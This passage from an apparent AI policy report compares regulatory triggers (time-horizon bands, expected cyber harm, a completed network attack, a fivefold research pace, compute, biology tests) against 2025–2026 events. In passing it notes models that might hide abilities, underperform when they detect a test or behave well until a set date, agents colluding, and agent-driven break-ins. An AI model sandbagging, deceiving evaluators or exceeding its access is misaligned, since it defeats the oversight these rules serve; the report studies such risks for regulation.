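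Feng and colleagues also explain why a lower level may offer little protection. If one agent can earn money alone and another can do so after a single approval, the risks are similar. Horizon bands have the same problem, since evaluators measure horizons without human help. Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep users from approving requests without thinking.

The Interface scale determines who is liable after an agent causes harm. It follows UK law on automated vehicles, under which responsibility shifts from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer when the car drives itself. Users would bear most of the liability at levels 1 and 2, and developers would bear much more of it at level 5. The brief is inconsistent about level 3, assigning liability to the user in one passage and describing a transition to developers in another. Users would always have a duty to choose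 and oversee agents carefully, because otherwise they could deploy highly autonomous agents and leave developers to pay for the damage.

Interface suggests that strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, might suit level 5. This would give developers a good reason to build in approval steps, and it could work well for ordinary harms such as an agent deleting a customer's records. It is much weaker protection against catastrophes, since no company could pay for the damage.

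Osogami's proposal is closer to licensing. A developer or deployer would tell the regulator which actions an agent may take and how many in a row, and would provide evidence that shorter sequences were safe. The regulator would then decide whether to allow deployment. Limits would vary by type of agent, and actions without outside effects, such as generating words while reasoning, might not count toward them.

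The size of each increase strongly affects how quickly the limit rises. Raising it from 10 actions to 1,000 would take 19 years at one extra action a week, but just under a year at 10% a week. Osogami intends to slow the growth of autonomy but does not set a pace. In an example about training compute, he treats a tenfold increase as small.

A safe record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. After 3,000 independent runs without one, a regulator could be 95% confident only that the chance per run is below about one in a thousand. Osogami warns that an agent might behave well until a particular date. He has no solution for agents that each stay within their own limit but end up collaborating by chance.

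Autonomy scales are most useful for setting deployers' duties. A model with a 40-hour time horizon may need few limits on its use if it suggests code for a person to approve, but it needs many more if it has unsupervised access to a company's bank account. The developer's duties to test the model and protect its weights are the same in both cases.

### Objections to horizon bands

A horizon rule would catch many harmless coding agents, because METR's tasks mostly involve software. Suppose a law covers 30 models, three of them dangerous, and 23 exceed the horizon trigger, including all three dangerous ones. If the law imposed heavy duties on every model above the trigger, 20 harmless models would bear them. Suppose instead that the law required those 23 models to be tested and imposed heavy duties only on the ones the test flagged. If the test identified 90% of dangerous models and wrongly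 flagged 10% of harmless ones, only about two harmless models would face heavy duties.

But the test has a 27% chance of missing at least one of the three dangerous models. Adding a second, independent test and acting if either shows danger would cut that to 3%, but would wrongly flag about four harmless models instead of two. Two similar tests might miss the same model, so the real improvement would probably be smaller. Screening also takes every developer some time. A follow-up of ten working days, like METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5, is tolerable. A follow-up like the beginners' laboratory trial would be far too slow, because participants worked for eight weeks and staff spent over a year on the whole project.

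Screening by time horizon cannot rule out hazards that need only a short horizon. A model with a horizon of an hour may give dangerous biological advice, and criminals who can retry easily may succeed at tasks far longer than its 50% horizon. Regulators should therefore require more tests when a reading is high, but should never use a low reading to waive tests that other evidence justifies. The bands could do more harm than good if regulators treat a low reading as proof of safety.

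Critics may also object that a small difference in readings can cause a large jump in duties. With the measurement error from the earlier example (a factor of 3.4), a model with a true horizon of 35 hours has a 42% chance of measuring above 40 hours, compared with 57% for a model with a true horizon of 45 hours. Requiring a licence for only one of them would be hard to justify.

The specimen reduces this problem because a reading above 40 hours adds only an audit unless tests show danger. A regulator could also keep duties in place until a model's reading falls to half the trigger, so that small changes between tests don't repeatedly switch the duties on and off. Some jumps in duties would remain, particularly at 160 hours, where unclear test results begin to count against the developer. If a model's reading is close to 160 hours, the regulator should pay for more measurements before deciding.

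Developers may hold scores down to avoid duties. A long horizon is good publicity now, but attaching heavy duties to a fixed number of hours would give developers a reason to score lower. A developer could give the agent poor tools, set a low token limit or submit a weaker version. It could also argue for whichever way of counting cheating gives the lowest horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was over 270 hours under one method and 11.3 hours under another. Stelling and colleagues mention that models might also hide their own abilities.

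Laws against false statements would only partly prevent developers from relying on weak tests. California and New York forbid materially misleading claims about catastrophic risk but exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, and a developer could plausibly defend a weak test on those grounds. The rule should therefore specify the tools, the budget and how cheating is treated, and let an outside evaluator choose which version to test. It makes sense to use the highest credible reading for screening. Employees may know when a company has rigged a test, so the whistleblower protections and anonymous reporting channels that Levi and colleagues describe in the Illinois law would also help.

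A regulator can also compare each reading with the horizon predicted from the model's general ability. Such predictions have been wrong by almost half, so a small gap means little, but a reading only a quarter of the prediction would justify a retest. Screening gives developers less reason to cheat because a high reading leads mainly to more tests. A developer that expects its model to fail those tests would still have a strong reason to avoid them, so the regulator should also test a random sample of models with low readings.

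## Testing the bands against 2025 and 2026, and against other triggers

If the specimen bands had been law from the start of 2025, companies would have had to run cyberattack tests two months before an AI model first completed AISI's simulated network attack. They would not have had to test for biological risks.

### When the best models entered each band

| Band | First model measured in it | Model available | 50% horizon | Reading public |
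|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 1 h | March 2025 |
| Workday | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | by early March 2026 |
| Work-week | GPT-6 Astra and other recent models | by September 2026 | about 40 h | November 2026 |
| Work-month | none so far | – | – | – |

The date for the work-week band is the least certain. Kinniment and colleagues published their update on 20 November, and the 40-hour figure comes from Faisal's account of it. But GPT-6 already existed in September, when Chan and colleagues noted that it failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks. So the best models had probably been in the band for at least two months before outsiders could know.

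The error bars also make it uncertain when the best models entered the workday band. The interval for Opus 4.5, from November 2025, reaches 20 hours, while the one for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours. The best models could therefore have entered the band in November 2025 or some time after February 2026.

The choice of success rate matters even more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 has an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. If the bands had used 80% horizons, even the duty to notify the regulator would have started at least nine months later.

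A law would also need a rule for changes to the task suite. When METR introduced its larger suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before.

### Eight events and the duties in force

In the table below, a warning is in time if the specimen already required tests for the hazard when the event happened. It is late if the tests would have started afterwards, and missed if no band requires them.

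| Date | Event | Best measured 50% horizon | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic releases Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because of biological risk | about 2 h | missed |
| July 2025 | OpenAI classes ChatGPT agent as High in biology | about 2 h | missed |
| Late 2025 | Progress at Anthropic begins to speed up | 2–5 h | late by about 4 months |
| November 2025 | Anthropic reports the GTG-1002 hacking campaign | 2–4 h | late by about 3 months |
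| April 2026 | Mythos Preview completes AISI's simulated network attack | about 12 h | in time by 2 months |
| July 2026 | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | at least 16 h | in time by 5 months |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's models plausibly cross its early-warning threshold for AI research | at least 16 h | in time by 5 months |
| November 2026 | METR reports a doubled pace of progress at Anthropic | at least 16 h | tests in time, audit late |

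Two months would have been enough to test Mythos Preview's ability to carry out cyberattacks, but the specimen allows 90 days for securing a model's weights. If the duty had depended on a reading from METR, the warning period might have been only about a month, since Cotra discussed the Opus 4.6 figure on 5 March and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April.

The verdict on the Hugging Face attack gives the specimen too much credit. The specimen would have required OpenAI to monitor its own agents by the time of the attack, but nobody knows whether monitoring would have stopped it.

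The last event also involved an official warning. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement in its stock-market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The specimen's work-week band requires an outside audit within 90 days of a reading. The reading was published on 20 November, so the audit would be due in February 2027, more than three months after METR finished its own assessment.

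### How much the verdicts depend on hindsight

The successes are partly circular because the network attack and the research speed-up were among the reasons for starting the specimen's tests at a workday. Levels published before the events provide a fairer test.

| Level | First reading clearly above it | Network attack, April 2026 | Early warning on research, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 h, bottom of Anthropic's old checkpoint | August 2025 | 8 months before | 11 months before |
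| 8 h, top of the checkpoint | February 2026 | 2 months before | 5 months before |
| 20 h, which METR judged too low for danger | November 2026 | 7 months after | 4 months after |
| 1 year at 80% success, Kokotajlo's figure for the automated coder | none so far | missed | missed |

Anthropic's checkpoint does well here, although it covered research and replication, not cyberattacks. A regulator who had used METR's or Kokotajlo's figures as triggers would have acted too late, though neither proposed them for that purpose.

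A regulator planning ahead would have had trouble as well. In March 2025, METR published a doubling time of about seven months. At that pace, going from an hour to a workday takes 21 months, so the regulator would have expected the workday band to begin in November 2026, nine months later than it did.

The table provides much less evidence about false alarms, because it lists only events that happened. Naam would probably call the workday reading of February 2026 a false alarm, since agents do far worse on real research work than on benchmarks. But OpenAI's in-house success rates imply a 50% horizon of only about 2 hours 13 minutes in October, so a workday trigger based on those tasks would still not have applied three months after the Hugging Face break-in. The benchmark would have been the better alarm, even though it may exaggerate what agents can do at work.

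### Expected harm as a trigger for cyberattacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed alternative to horizon bands. It proposes a common minimum for all companies, measured the same way, so that no company gains by choosing a weaker threshold than its competitors. Companies could still set stricter limits for themselves.

For misuse, they start from expected harm. For each kind of attack:

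expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They estimate that cybercrime currently costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide the total among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million of harm per successful attack, for a total of $100 billion. If anyone could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview, they assume there would be 5,000 extra attempts a year (10% more), of which 60% would succeed. The extra harm would be 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

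Adding up all ten kinds gives $67.9 billion of extra harm a year. The total depends heavily on who has access to the model:

| Access to the model | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public service | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| Company's own staff only | under $0.01 billion |

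Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, the figure in California's definition of a catastrophe. To get below $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. They admit the comparison is loose, because California's figure applies to a single incident and their totals are yearly.

This approach accounts for access much better than a horizon band does, since a model's time horizon is the same whether a company sells it to everyone or keeps it in a laboratory. It also lets a regulator compare different safeguards in the same unit. But almost every input is the paper's own guess, including the effect of vetting customers. The 60% success rate comes from AISI's simulation, which had no active defenders. Multiplying estimates for the separate stages of an attack gives only 8.4%, and the paper doesn't explain the sevenfold gap. It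 also doesn't include any benefit from defenders using AI.

The dollar total is also a poor trigger because it barely distinguishes between models. About $50 billion of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, simple malware and similar crimes. A model that never completed AISI's simulated attack would still have a total of $49.9 billion, about fifty times the $1 billion limit.

Anterola and colleagues base their trigger on AISI's 32-step attack rather than on the dollar figure. They propose extra safeguards for any model that completes the attack at least some of the time, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, fixed software and a number of attempts chosen in advance. To guard against a single lucky run, they require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with the method they name, even one success meets that requirement.

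A lucky run is a small concern because a model can hardly complete 32 steps by accident. Missing a capable model is a bigger concern, since a model that completes the attack 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten independent attempts.

The test would have flagged Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity and added safeguards. Mythos Preview performed better on the same simulation, but Anthropic's policy no longer had a cyber threshold. A common minimum would have applied equally to both models.

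However, the trigger fires only when a model can carry out the whole attack, which happened two months after the workday band began. A trigger based on partial progress would have given more notice. The best models averaged 11 of the 32 steps in November 2025, 16 in February 2026 and 22 in April. A trigger at half the steps would have fired with Opus 4.6 in February, the same month the workday band began, although choosing that threshold also benefits from hindsight.

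### Why biology has no number yet

For biology, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula with casualties instead of dollars, and conclude that nobody can yet justify a specific number. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no data to check estimates of their frequency and success, whereas bad estimates of cyber harm can be corrected using records of real breaches.

An attack also succeeds only if each of several stages does, so the chances of success at each stage multiply. If a physical stage fails 99 times in 100, the attack has at most a 1% chance of success, even if a model makes the planning perfect. Most existing tests measure knowledge and planning, where models already score highly. Anterola and colleagues want a future trigger to depend on how much AI helps with the physical stages, and suggest it could be set at a doubling of the overall chance of success.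 That trigger would need specialists' estimates for each stage, which don't exist yet.

Anthropic has also run trials of how much its models help people write biological protocols. Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful, although its time horizon was more than twice as long. This is weak evidence, because the trials were small and a model may underperform when it detects a test, but it fits the other signs that software horizons are a poor guide to biological risk.

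Anthropic and OpenAI took precautions in 2025 without a time-horizon figure, because their tests couldn't rule out danger. A regulator could adopt the same standard now.

### Five times the normal pace of progress

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a limit on the rate of progress. A company crosses it if a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months.

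They get this from two company thresholds. OpenAI's is progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months, and Anthropic's is two years of progress in one. Five times the pace for three months produces 15 months of progress, 12 more than normal. Twice the pace for a year also produces 12 extra months. They treat the two as equivalent and choose the fivefold version as a minimum that every company should be able to accept.

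To apply the rule, they divide the gain in a company's score on a capability index by the time between two models, then compare the result with an earlier trend. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index gave Opus 4.5 a score of 145 and Mythos Preview, released 134 days later, a score of 161:

(161 − 145) / 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year

The trend from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 16.4 points a year, which gives a ratio of 2.66, so Mythos Preview doesn't cross the limit. Measuring from Opus 4.6 gives a ratio of 3.29, but Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were only 61 days apart.

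The rule therefore gives no warning of the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. Progress could run at twice the old pace for years without coming near the fivefold limit, even though that pace would meet Anthropic's own threshold.

By Cotra's reasoning, that limit is far away. Progress comes from more computing power and better software, and better software comes from experiments and researchers. She estimates that researchers would have to work roughly four to nine times as fast to double the overall pace, and faster still once ideas become harder to find. If the inputs in each pair count equally, they would have to work nine times as fast to double the pace and 81 times as fast to quintuple it.

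A better version would measure the extra progress directly. Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic gained about seven months on the old trend. At that pace, it would have been a full year ahead by early July 2026. At the 1.9-fold pace METR measured from October 2025, it would have reached that point by about mid-November. A trigger set at six extra months would have applied in April.

Any such rule needs a scale on which each point represents the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property. If each point above 145 represented twice as much real progress as earlier points, the ratio for Mythos Preview would be 5.3 instead of 2.66 and would cross the limit. This objection applies fully to forecasts of when models will reach the next horizon band, but less to the bands themselves, because a threshold only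 needs to put models in the right order.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the rate. Companies can delay a release or keep their best model internal, so Anterola and colleagues think audits may be necessary. Even after METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic, the public had to rely on its judgement more than METR thinks ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

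### Training compute and direct measures

Compute thresholds warn earliest of all, before training begins, but they cover every sufficiently large model and say little about which one is dangerous.

They can also miss progress that happens after initial training. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed comparing models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* says OpenAI's figures show little difference in initial training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over the same period, the time horizon grew about a hundredfold, from 3.5 minutes to the roughly 6 hours that Lee's figures imply, so a trigger based on perplexity would have missed most of that growth.

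Unlike compute, perplexity reflects gains in efficiency, and OpenAI's models have improved on it again since GPT-5.3. But scores depend on the test text and on how a model divides text into pieces, so models from different companies are hard to compare.

For AI research, regulators could look directly at what AI does inside companies. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure for the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A regulator who received the figure monthly would have had a clear signal well before METR's report in November. However, Anthropic produces the figure itself and could change what counts toward it.

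Chan and colleagues recommend standard reports to governments and outside auditors on the pace of progress, the share of research done by AI, and how companies divide spending between people and computing power. They say existing rules either don't cover this internal use of AI well enough or don't specify which indicators to report. OpenAI also supports mandatory public reporting of such indicators, which should make the proposal easier to pass.

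| Trigger | Warning on this record | Can outsiders check it? | How a company could avoid it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon bands | two months before the network attack | yes for released models, but with wide error bars | poor tools or a low token limit | biology |
| Expected cyber harm | far too early to separate models | hardly, most inputs are guesses | optimistic claims about safeguards | hazards without reliable data |
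| Completed network attack | at the event | yes, with access and a test network | a weak agent set-up | other kinds of attack, partial ability |
| Fivefold pace of progress | none | partly, internal models are hidden | timing its releases | a sustained doubling |
| Training compute | before training | with difficulty | improving models after training | small models and better methods |
| Biological tests | by May 2025 | partly, companies run many themselves | weak tests | help with physical work |

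### The case for bands, for specific thresholds and for both

Horizon bands are most useful for hazards that nobody has prepared for. In early 2026, Anthropic had no cyber threshold, but a workday trigger would have required cyber tests anyway. Bands also apply the same scale to every company and give a rough date for the next level. The record supports using them to start tests, though the evidence comes from a few events and one organisation's measurements.

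Hazard-specific thresholds are fairer to developers, because they don't impose duties on the developer of a harmless coding model for its skill at long programming tasks. They can also identify danger when time horizons don't. Biological tests led to precautions when the best measured horizon was about two hours, and a completed network attack is much more convincing evidence of danger than an imprecise horizon estimate of 12 hours. Their weakness is that each hazard needs a good test designed in advance, and nobody has designed one for the physical stages of a biological attack.

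Using both would have worked better on this record than using either alone. Every leading model would have had biological tests from the start, whatever its horizon. The measured horizon of a workday in February 2026 would have triggered the network simulation and reports on the pace of research. The simulation would have shown that Opus 4.6 could get halfway through the attack. The regulator would then have had two months to prepare before a model completed the attack in April, which would have triggered the heavier duties.

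The combination would still have come too late for the GTG-1002 campaign, which Anthropic reported when the best horizons were two to four hours. The regulator would have needed cyber tests in the hour band to catch it. Even in that band, AISI's simulation might not have helped, since Opus 4.5 completed an average of only 11 of the simulation's 32 steps that month. A human operator made the campaign's critical decisions, so a test for that hazard would also have to give the agent a human operator.
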